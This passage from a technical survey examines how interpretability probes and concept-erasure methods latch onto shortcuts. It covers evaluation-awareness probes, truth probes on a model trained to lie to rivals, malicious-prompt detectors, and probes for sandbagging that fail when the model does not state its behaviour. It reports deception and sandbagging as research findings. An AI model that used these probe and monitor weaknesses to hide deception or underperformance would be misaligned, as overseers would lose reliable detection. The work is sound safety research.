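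The result for phrases also depends on the setting. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, erasing the phrase-end feature lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4.

In a second control, the researchers tested whether the erasure removed other properties too. They gave the network the true value of the erased property and retrained the word-prediction layer. Accuracy returned to 92.7% for the 45 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing the relations had removed something else. Supplying the property to the unedited network also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so part of any recovery comes from the retraining itself.

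### When the shortcut and the intended feature overlap

For a bird classifier, the same test would erase the background and see whether the predictions change. This is hard to interpret if the background and the bird have overlapping directions. Suppose the activations are

h = y(1, 0) + s(0.6, 0.8)

where the intended feature y and the shortcut s are each +1 or −1. Projecting out the shortcut's direction turns (1, 0) into (0.64, −0.48). The squared length falls from 1 to 0.64, so the erasure removes 36% of it, which is the square of the cosine between the two directions. For a classifier that uses only the first activation, the contribution of y also falls by 36%. Its accuracy may then drop partly because the intended feature is weaker.

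LEACE avoids this loss if y and s are uncorrelated in the data used to fit it. But if they agree on 90% of those examples, the average activations for the two values of s differ partly because y differs, so LEACE also removes some information about y.

| Erasure | How often y and s agree | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Projection along (0.6, 0.8) | Any rate | y(0.64, −0.48) |
| LEACE | 50% | y(1, 0) |
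| LEACE | 90% | (y − 0.8s)(1, 0) |

The erasure in the last row can wrongly suggest that a classifier relies on the shortcut. A classifier with the weights (1, −0.75) ignores the shortcut before the erasure, because its score is exactly y. Afterwards its score is y − 0.8s. On the 90% of examples where the features agree, the size of the score falls from 1 to 0.2, so a little noise would cause errors. Someone running the test would conclude that the classifier had relied on s, although the erasure created that dependence.

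*Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes two ways to protect the task. One, called SPLINCE, also requires the activations to keep their covariance with the task label. The other requires equal averages only among examples with the same task label. In the example above, the second method gives the direction (0.6, 0.8), with no contribution from y. After erasing that direction, a probe could still predict s with 90% accuracy, but only through y.

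### Why a probe for one concept uses another

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a probe for a concept, such as a shortcut, may use other activations even when the concept's own activations are enough to predict it perfectly. They assume that the network is frozen, that the concept and the task have separate activations centred on zero, and that the concept's activations alone separate its two values perfectly. They also assume that the probe maximises the margin, as logistic regression without a penalty eventually does on separable data.

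The probe will then also use the task's activations if these predict the concept correctly for the examples closest to the ideal probe's boundary, even if they are wrong for all the others. Tilting the boundary slightly towards the task's activations moves the closest examples farther from it, and the other examples are far enough away that they can move nearer without becoming the closest.

In an invented example, a model has one activation for the concept and one for the task. The data are the three points in the table and the same points with both signs reversed. A probe that uses only the concept activation classifies the concept perfectly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both activations equally is also perfectly accurate and has a larger margin, 1.41, so a trained probe will use this direction. Projecting out that direction replaces the task activation with half the difference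 between the task and concept activations.

| Concept activation | Task activation | Task activation after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −2 |

Before the erasure, a classifier that used only the sign of the task activation was right on every point. Afterward, it cannot classify the first point and gets the second wrong. Kumar and colleagues prove that later projections cannot undo this mixing. Removing each new direction also shortens the activations, so repeating the projection enough times can destroy all the information in them.

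Their experiments began with classifiers that should not use the concept, because it had the same value in every training example, so a correct erasure should not change them. One task was to detect contradictions between two sentences, with negation words as the concept. After iterative nullspace projection, the classifier did no better than guessing when negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure. On two tasks with tweets, where the concepts were the writer's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60% when the concept and the label were correlated.

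Stopping the erasure early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the concept to be erased was sentence length, which agreed with the correct label on 80% of the examples. By the time accuracy began to drop, changing the length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure.

Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that these classifiers used the concept. Its control removes the same number of random directions, but these usually overlap little with the task's features. The control therefore doesn't account for task features that are removed along with the concept.

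To measure the reliance that remains after an erasure, Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score:

score = |1 − A / A*|

Here A is the classifier's accuracy on the conflicting examples, and A* is a clean classifier's accuracy on the same examples. The clean classifier is trained on data in which the concept never varies. If A is 60% and A* is 80%, the score is 0.25. On the synthetic task, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with the effect of changing the concept in the text. One weakness is that the clean classifier learns from fewer examples. Another is that, because of the absolute value, a classifier that beats the clean one also gets a positive score.

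The researchers also tested adversarial removal, which trains the network to do the task while preventing a probe from detecting the concept. It lowered the spuriousness score on the contradiction task, but the score stayed well above zero. It brought no significant improvement on the tweets.

### Removing latents that look irrelevant

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces SHIFT, which removes individual SAE latents instead of a probe's direction. SHIFT ranks latents by their effect on a classifier's output, whereas the search in the previous section ranked them by how much they differ between classes. A person then examines the highest-ranked latents and picks out those that seem irrelevant to the task, which SHIFT sets to zero.

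Testing thousands of latents one at a time would be slow, so SHIFT estimates the effect of setting a latent to zero from a gradient. If a is the latent's value and m is the classifier's loss, then

effect ≈ −a · ∂m/∂a

To improve the estimate, the researchers averaged the gradient over ten points between the latent's actual value and zero.

The researchers tested SHIFT on short professional biographies. The classifier was a linear readout on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and had to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The search returned 67 latents, and they judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. The table shows results on a balanced test set.

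| Classifier | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Answer matches gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 24.4% | 87.4% |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% |
| Removed, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| 55 latents chosen using balanced labels | 88.5% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 49.4% |

The original classifier mostly detected gender. Removing the 55 latents corrected most of this without any conflicting examples, and the latents people chose worked at least as well as those selected using the balanced labels. This is direct evidence that the classifier relied on the removed latents, because removing them changed its output. However, the SAEs did not reconstruct 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, and nobody could inspect that part.

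A later reanalysis showed that the task was too easy to be good evidence that SHIFT is useful. Ten of the 55 latents came from an SAE just after the embedding, where activations represent single tokens without context. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% in the worst group, compared with 84% and 58.5% when only the other 45 were removed.

Deleting gendered pronouns and titles from the biographies worked without any SAE. A first-layer probe trained on the edited text reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst group. On the fourth layer, which the original experiment used, accuracy was 86.5%, slightly lower than with SHIFT.

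The reanalysis does not show that SHIFT fails. SHIFT can reveal the gender shortcut to someone who had not suspected it, whereas a person must already suspect gender to think of deleting gendered words. But the experiment cannot show whether SHIFT would work on a shortcut that no list of words captures, such as a preference for answers that flatter the user.

In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues applied a similar edit to an image classifier. They trained an SAE on the classifier's last hidden layer, then used a small set of images labelled for whether the shortcut was present to calculate each latent's correlation with those labels. They set the 1% of latents with the highest correlations to zero, rebuilt the activations and passed them to the original last layer. Unlike SHIFT, this method requires knowing the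 shortcut in advance, but nobody has to interpret the latents.

In a dataset of skin lesions, half of the benign images and almost none of the malignant ones contained coloured bandages. With 25 labelled images from each of the four groups, muting raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 33.5% to 74.9%. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 67.9% to 83.3%. For the skin lesions, muting with just 50 benign images, half of them with bandages, raised worst-group accuracy to 74.3%.

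Accuracy rose sharply as the first latents were muted, then stayed level until more than 70% had been muted. Ahsan and colleagues take this as a sign that the SAE separates the shortcut cleanly from the intended feature. They did not mute random latents for comparison, so it is unclear how much the choice of latents mattered.

### Is the intended feature present but outweighed?

A classifier may follow a shortcut even though its activations contain everything it needs to do the task properly. In the earlier example, where h = y(1, 0) + s(0.6, 0.8), a last layer with weights (1, 1) computes the score y + 1.4s, so the classifier is wrong on every conflicting example. With the same activations but weights (1, −0.75), the score is y, so the classifier is always right.

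*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, uses this idea to repair classifiers. The method, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train a network on the biased data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer and calculate the last hidden layer's activations for a smaller set of examples, with equal numbers from every group.
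3. Fit a logistic regression to those activations and use it as the new last layer.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the method to measure how well a network has learned the intended feature. On Waterbirds, a network trained in the ordinary way had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8%, which rose to 91.1% after they retrained the last layer. A network trained to minimise the loss in the worst group, the objective Sagawa and colleagues introduced, had a worst-group accuracy of 90.6% before retraining and 90.0% after.

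The two networks therefore contained similarly good information about the birds. The special objective had mainly changed how the last layer weighted that information. The pattern held on six image and text datasets, where no special training method kept an advantage of more than one or two points after retraining. The choice of pretraining made a much larger difference.

### Entangled features in pretrained networks

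In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) found that deleting the activations that respond to the background only partly works. They took a ResNet-50 trained on everyday photographs, froze it and fitted readouts to its activations for Waterbirds. They measured how strongly each activation depended on pixels inside and outside the bird, then kept the 100 activations that favoured the bird most.

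| Readout | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| All activations, biased data | 60.2% |
| 100 activations that favour the bird | 67.7% |
| Activations after linear separation | 78.7% |
| The same, reduced to 20 directions | 81.7% |
| All activations, balanced data | 82.9% |

The researchers trained the linear separation to split the activations into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background and a remainder. They repeated examples from the smaller groups so that all groups had equal weight. This linear mapping recovered most of the difference, so the bird and the background were largely present as separate directions, although single activations mixed them. In DINOv2, another pretrained network, keeping the activations that favoured the bird did not help.

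Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) reached a similar conclusion about networks after last-layer retraining in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*. They scored each activation by how much of the image region it responded to belonged to the shortcut. In their skin-lesion data, the shortcut was a colour patch that appeared in nearly half of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. The table shows the results for a ResNet-18, including the average score of the activations in use.

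| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, before | Worst-group accuracy, after | Shortcut score, before | Shortcut score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 46% | 82% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Skin lesions | 37% | 71% | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Retraining the last layer set 52% of its weights to zero on Waterbirds and 80% on the skin lesions, but the average score barely changed. The new layer had not selected the activations that ignore the shortcut, so Le and colleagues conclude that it combines the activations differently. This can work as in the example with the weights (1, −0.75), where the second activation contains only the shortcut, but the readout must include it to cancel the shortcut in the first.

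Removing the activations with the highest shortcut scores helped much less, raising worst-group accuracy on the skin lesions only from 37% to 40%. The researchers also tried to remove the connections that encoded the patch throughout the network. The patch then made little difference to the predictions, but accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%. Some of the removed connections apparently also helped detect cancer.

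### What recovery shows about the original network

A retrained last layer is a new linear probe, so high worst-group accuracy after retraining shows that the intended feature is decodable, but not how much the original last layer used it. The original network's accuracy on examples where the shortcut conflicts with the intended feature is better evidence of that use.

The network may also have learned the feature before it was trained on biased data. Darbinyan and colleagues fit a balanced readout to a network that had never been trained on Waterbirds and got a worst-group accuracy of 82.9%. Izmailov and colleagues reached 91.1% with a fine-tuned ResNet-50. The experiments differ in other ways, but much of what the retrained layer recovered probably came from pretraining. To measure what fine-tuning added, researchers would need to fit the same balanced readout to the network before and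 after fine-tuning.

Retraining can also fail when the activations do contain the feature. Ahsan and colleagues compared retraining with muting latents, using 25 or 200 labelled images per group. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset and network | Original | Muting, 25 | Retraining, 25 | Muting, 200 | Retraining, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
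| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |

For the ResNet-50 on skin lesions, retraining with 25 images per group lowered the worst group's accuracy, while retraining with 200 per group raised it to 73.0%. The activations were the same in both cases, so the drop came from fitting 2,048 weights to only 100 images. Muting did better here because it kept the original last layer and used the labels only to choose latents. On Waterbirds with AlexNet, an older and simpler network, retraining did better than muting with both 25 and 200 images per group.

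If retraining the last layer fails even with plenty of data, the failure is more informative, but only about the last hidden layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes before that layer. They fitted the new classifier to features selected from all layers and report significant gains in worst-group accuracy on several standard datasets. A network may therefore have computed the intended feature at an earlier layer even if no readout on the last one can recover it.

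## When does the probe itself learn a shortcut?

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can learn a shortcut too. This is likely when an easier feature, such as the format or source of a text, matches the label throughout the probe's training data. Testing the probe on examples where that feature and the label disagree, or on data from a new source, can expose the problem, but testing it on held-out examples from the same data will not.

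### Detecting tests or detecting their format

Language models can sometimes distinguish tests from ordinary use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Tests would be misleading if a model behaved well only while being tested. To look for evaluation awareness, researchers have fitted probes that separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. But benchmark questions usually have a fixed layout, such as a question with four lettered options, and ordinary requests rarely do, so a probe could separate the two by detecting the layout alone.

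*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates a prompt's context (evaluation or ordinary use) from its format (benchmark or free-form) by using a set of prompts for each of the four combinations.

| Format | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues | User requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations |

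A language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote the user requests that suited a benchmark format, with instructions to keep the original task and not mention a test. Devbunova also matched the benchmark questions and the original requests by length; their median lengths were 248 and 113 characters, respectively. In each of 30 length bands, the two sets had the same number of prompts, for a total of 1,076 per set.

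The probes were logistic regressions on the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An ordinary probe was trained only on the benchmark questions and the original user requests, as in earlier work, and a crossed probe was trained on all four sets. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as "evaluation" at layer 24.

| Prompts | Correct class | Ordinary probe | Crossed probe |
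|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue openings | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Ordinary use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten user requests | Ordinary use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe gave almost the same answers as a rule based on format alone. It was nearly perfect on the two kinds of prompt it was trained on, but its average accuracy over the four sets was only 51%. Results were similar at the other layers.

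A formal tone does not explain this, because the ordinary probe classified almost none of the requests as evaluation when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in academic language without changing their layout. Leaked answers do not explain it either. DeepSeek-V3 had filled in an "Answer:" field in some rewritten questions, and before Devbunova removed these fields, the probe classified only 55–70% of the rewritten requests as evaluation.

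Devbunova concludes that the crossed probe learned to detect the context. The evidence for this is weaker, because the probe's test prompts came from the same four sets as its training prompts, so it could have learned to recognise the sources instead. The dialogue openings make this quite plausible, since an opening line alone omits the task that made the dialogue a test. A probe that classifies every such line as "evaluation" may be detecting scripted dialogue, or prompt length, since these lines were shorter than the other prompts.

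Neither probe detected tests from new sources. Devbunova ran both probes on 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks for language models, and both classified every request as ordinary use. Crossing context with format had therefore removed one shortcut but had not produced a general detector of tests.

Whether format is a shortcut depends on the purpose of the probe. A question with four lettered options is good evidence of a test, because few users write that way. But a probe that relies on this evidence cannot show whether a model recognises a test designed to look like ordinary use. The experiment also covers only one language model.

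### Later tests of evaluation awareness

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used Devbunova's prompts to test the judgements of 32 language models instead of probes. The best model separated evaluation from ordinary use with an AUC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.491, compared with 0.644 on chat transcripts where format and context were not crossed. The models' own answers therefore seem to depend heavily on format too.

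Nayan and colleagues also found that probes were more robust to rewording than the models' answers. On another set of prompts, rewording lowered the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B's answers from 57.5% to 33.8%, while a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUC of at least 0.98. They take this as evidence of a signal that does not depend on format. However, rewording preserves a prompt's topic, so a probe that detected a difference in topic between the two classes would also pass this test.

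*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) kept benchmark questions out of the probe's training data. It used 16 pairs of prompts that described the other party as either a real user or an AI evaluator, and took the average difference in activations as the probe's direction. At the best layer, this direction separated user conversations from an honesty benchmark with an AUC above 0.7 in all six models tested. But the two sets of test prompts again differed in format as well as context.

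The rank correlation between the probes' scores and signs of test awareness in the models' responses was also low, below 0.19 in every model and layer. This is weak evidence against the probes, because at least 93.9% of the responses showed no such signs, which left little variation to predict. A model may also detect a test without this showing in its response.

None of these studies has a record of whether the model took a given prompt for a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to create one in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then checked whether ten probes built on the original model could predict the sign before it appeared. The best probe had a median AUC of 0.661 over four sets of prompts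 and was close to chance on two of them.

The section sign is an imperfect label. With the main system prompt, it appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU questions but only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench requests, so it mostly marks exam-style questions. Format is not the only factor, though, because telling the model it was not in a test reduced the rate below 1% on every set of prompts. The extra training may also have changed the activations enough to make probes built on the original model less accurate.

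### Accurate directions that track something else

One of the ten probes used the same 16 pairs of prompts as Heidari and colleagues. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, it predicted the section sign with an AUC of 0.931, but on the other three sets its AUC was between 0.44 and 0.50. The BBH prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. A direction that separated these two kinds of prompt could therefore score well without detecting whether the model recognised a test.

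A small calculation shows how a concept direction can come to track a correlate. Let the concept c and another feature s each be +1 or −1 equally often, and let them agree on 90% of examples. Suppose the activations are

h = (c, a·s)

where a sets the scale of the other feature. A common way to find a concept's direction is to subtract the average activations without the concept from those with it. This gives a direction proportional to (1, 0.8a), and the score is

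h·(1, 0.8a) = c + 0.8a²·s

The next table shows the results for two values of a. The cosine is between the direction found and (1, 0), the direction that changes only c.

| Scale, a | Direction | Score | Accuracy for c | Cosine with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.8) | c + 0.8s | 100% | 0.78 |
| 3 | (1, 2.4) | c + 7.2s | 90% | 0.38 |

With a = 3, the direction follows s on every conflicting example, and its 90% accuracy comes entirely from the correlation. With a = 1, it classifies every example correctly but still mixes the two features. A researcher who moved the activations along this direction to test the effect of c would also change s. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a direction isolates the concept.

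The same problem can affect the concept scores described in the first section. If most example images of water also contain boats, the direction for "water" may partly measure boats.

Logistic regression with almost no penalty would find (1, 0) at either scale, like the unpenalised regression in the fourth section. But without conflicting examples, no fitting method could determine which feature the label refers to.

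### Perfect aliasing in truth probes

Researchers have proposed truth probes as lie detectors, because a probe that decodes the true answer while the model gives a false one might reveal deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that such a probe can fail on a deceptive model because of the data the probe was trained on. The failure alone is therefore not evidence that the model has hidden the truth or no longer represents it.

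In Jayabahu's experiment, the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user asks for it. The model should tell the truth to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial, so the prescribed answer does not always go with the same letter.

| User | True bit | Prescribed answer | In an ally-only training set |
|---|---|---|---|
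| Ally | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Ally | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Rival | 0 | 1 | No |
| Rival | 1 | 0 | No |

In the two ally rows, the true bit and the prescribed answer are identical. A probe trained on these rows to predict the truth therefore has the same training data as one trained to predict the prescribed answer, and learns the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Adding more ally trials or testing on held-out ones cannot resolve it, because the two labels agree there too.

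Devbunova's ordinary probe had the same problem, because every evaluation prompt in its training data had a benchmark format and no other prompt did.

On rival trials, the truth and the prescribed answer are opposite labels. Swapping the positive and negative examples turns an AUC of A into 1 − A, so any probe's AUCs for the two labels add up to 1. A probe that perfectly detects the prescribed answer has an AUC of 0 for the truth, even if the activations also encode the truth.

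Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning to play this game, and the trained model lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, the ally-only probe had an average AUC of 0.006 for the truth over three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit was still decodable, although a reader could conclude from the ally-only score that it had disappeared.

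The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, and Jayabahu did not compare probes with equal numbers. But too little data probably doesn't explain an AUC of 0.006, because a probe that had learned nothing would score about 0.5. The mixed probe also cannot have succeeded just by using a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role. The true bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no such sum fits both cases.

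When two labels are perfectly aliased in a probe's training data, the probe can follow either one on new examples. Two other trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the true bit was. Probes trained only on these models' ally trials predicted the true bit on rival trials with AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969, so they mostly followed the truth.

Jayabahu found an even clearer case with Llama-3.1-8B, which followed instructions to deceive rivals without extra training. For one version of the instructions, a newly fitted probe and a probe fitted under different instructions were both 100% accurate on held-out ally trials. Although their accuracy there was identical, on the same rival trials the new probe had an AUC for the truth of 0.080, compared with 0.986 for the other probe.

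In the main experiment, the prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may detect a copy of the prompt rather than anything the model has worked out. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. The mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, whereas it could decode a stated bit by layer 4. This suggests that the probe was not just detecting a copy of the prompt in this version. But the models did not deceive reliably there, so Jayabahu could not reproduce the main result.

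Labels can also overlap without being identical. Some researchers train deception probes to separate honest from deceptive instructions and use the instruction as a stand-in for whether the model lied. If both instructions are equally common, the two labels agree at the rate

½ · [(1 − lying rate under honest instructions) + lying rate under deceptive instructions]

For example, suppose a model lies 5% of the time under honest instructions and 80% of the time under deceptive ones. With equal numbers of each instruction, the labels for lying and for the instruction agree on 87.5% of examples. Only the remaining 12.5% can show whether the probe detects lying or the instruction. If the model always follows its instructions, the two labels agree on every example, so no example can show which one the probe detects.

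### Leaving out a whole dataset

Combining many datasets can also create a shortcut. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied probes that detect malicious prompts, including requests for harmful content, attempts to bypass a model's safety training, and instructions hidden in emails or other data that a model processes. The roughly 105,000 prompts came from 18 datasets, which Fomin reduced to 17 by merging two similar ones. Six of the 17 contained only malicious prompts and five contained only benign ones, so a probe could label every prompt in those eleven correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from.

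Ordinary cross-validation puts prompts from the same dataset in both the training and test data. Fomin compared it with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains a probe on all datasets except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation but 0.912 on the held-out datasets. Across four models, the difference ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

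Six datasets had their own test sets, which allows a comparison of accuracy on each.

| Dataset | Accuracy, dataset also in training | Accuracy, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples of prompts from each dataset, so the differences between them are approximate. Because these differences also vary greatly, the overall AUC poorly predicts how a probe will do on a given new source.

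Some of the loss may have causes other than shortcuts. Mosscap consists of attempts to make a model reveal a password, and leaving it out also removes the only examples of this kind of attack. The AUC of 0.912 also combines scores from different probes. If one probe tends to give higher scores than another, the combined AUC can fall even when each separates its own malicious and benign prompts well.

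A classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy from the activations and 96.6% from SAE latents, which is more direct evidence that a dataset shortcut was available. The malicious-prompt probe could easily have used this information, but the result does not show that it did.

### The retention score

To find latents whose influence depends on a single dataset, Fomin fitted a readout to the SAE latents and repeated the fit with each dataset left out in turn. If w is a latent's weight with all datasets and w(−i) is its weight without dataset i, its retention score is

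r = min over i of w(−i)/w

The score is near 1 if the weight stays about the same or grows no matter which dataset is removed. It is near 0 if removing one dataset almost eliminates the weight, and negative if removing one changes the weight's sign. The next table shows an invented example with three datasets.

| Datasets in training | Weight | Divided by 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.80 | |
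| B and C | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| A and C | 0.88 | 1.10 |
| A and B | 0.024 | 0.03 |

Here r is 0.03 because the weight almost vanishes without dataset C. This could happen if the latent is active equally often on malicious and benign prompts in A and B, but mostly on malicious ones in C. In the real data, one latent kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the Jayavibhav dataset, even though that latent was much more active on malicious prompts overall.

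Fomin examined the 50 latents with the largest weights and flagged those with a score below 0.5 as shortcuts. These made up 28% of the 50 on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The proportion depends strongly on the threshold. On Llama, it was 14% with a threshold of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

A low score does not prove that a latent is a shortcut. Six of the 14 flagged latents on Llama depended on Mosscap. They might respond to the system prompt that all Mosscap examples share, which would be a shortcut, or to attempts to extract a password, which would be legitimate evidence. Weight can also move between latents that carry similar information while the predictions barely change. Because the score is a minimum, testing more datasets can lower it but never raise it, so more latents will fall below a fixed threshold by chance.

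Removing the 14 flagged latents changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points. Other latents apparently carried the same information, and Fomin does not claim that the flagged ones caused the drop on new datasets.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies. The table shows how each changed average accuracy on the datasets left out.

| Remedy | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Training against a classifier that predicts the dataset | +0.4 |
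| Projecting out 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting examples by 1/(dataset size) | −1.0 |
| Weighting examples by 1/√(dataset size) | −0.5 |
| Giving each type of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign examples | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Setting 22 flagged latents to zero (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

None came close to restoring cross-validation performance. The projection raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset of malicious emails but lowered it by 34.4 points on a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. Projecting out 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify datasets therefore seem to overlap with those that help detect attacks, so removing them also removes useful information, as with the erasure methods in the previous section.

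### Harmful words and written clues

Probes for harmful requests can also depend on wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with more than 98% accuracy when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Simple classifiers based on word counts were 84–100% accurate, and most exceeded 95%. High accuracy on these datasets therefore does not establish that the probes detected anything beyond vocabulary and phrasing.

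The probes did much worse on new datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B was 99.5% accurate on prompts like those in its training data, but detected only 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench.

Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their sentence structure. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. They also had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions to change their structure. The table gives results for AdvBench when the training data included harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset. In the last two columns, the correct answer is always "harmless".

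| Model | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, made harmless | Accuracy, then paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes classified at least about three quarters of the harmless versions as harmful, but paraphrasing removed most of these errors. This is strong evidence that the probes relied on sentence structure. Individual words also affected their classifications. Wang and colleagues report false positive rates of 40–80% on harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as one about killing a Python process (stopping a running program).

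For other behaviours, the clue may be an explicit statement in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examined probes meant to detect biased responses and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The prompt or the model's written reasoning sometimes stated the behaviour. The researchers also trained models to show each behaviour without mentioning it, and compared the probes' AUCs on these models with those in the usual evaluations.

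| Behaviour | AUC, usual evaluation | AUC, behaviour not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 |

The comparison is between different models, and training may have changed how they represent the behaviour as well as what they wrote. But removing the text that reveals the behaviour from the probe's input also lowered the AUC, by 8 to 38 percentage points depending on the setting. A statement such as "I will answer incorrectly" is legitimate evidence of sandbagging, but a monitor that reads only the text could detect it too, and a model that hides its behaviour may not write it.

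### Remedies and the evidence for them

**Crossed designs.** Adding conflicting examples to the training data greatly improved the probes in both Jayabahu's and Devbunova's experiments. However, Jayabahu's mixed probe also had more training data, and Devbunova's crossed probe still missed every test prompt from the two safety benchmarks. Crossing also can't address features that the researcher doesn't think to cross.

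Conflicting examples may also be hard to obtain. Rewriting a request as a multiple-choice question is easy, but a truth probe needs examples in which the model lies, along with the correct answers. Someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may have no such examples. Instructing the model to lie can supply them, but a probe trained on them may detect the instruction.

**Held-out sources.** Testing a probe on a source left out of training can reveal shortcuts that nobody has identified, although it does not remove them. The result depends on how much the new source differs from the training data. Fomin's probes detected 71.1% of harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when only one of the two was left out of training, but 44.6% when both were. The two datasets are similar, so leaving out only one made the probes look more general than they were.

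Such tests can also support a probe. In Jayabahu's version with an inferred bit, a mixed probe trained on two kinds of question decoded the bit from layer 28 onwards on two other kinds, with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.98. This rules out reliance on the exact wording of the training questions, but it does not show that the probe would work on other kinds of inference, because the new questions required the same type of comparison.

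A "not present" class is a remedy for probes that predict a property of an object without finding the object. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) studied models that process both images and text. Each picture showed five coloured shapes labelled with letters, and a probe had to predict the colour of shape A from the activations for a small patch of the picture. In pilot experiments, the probe was almost perfectly accurate on some patches because it predicted the colour in the patch without identifying shape A.

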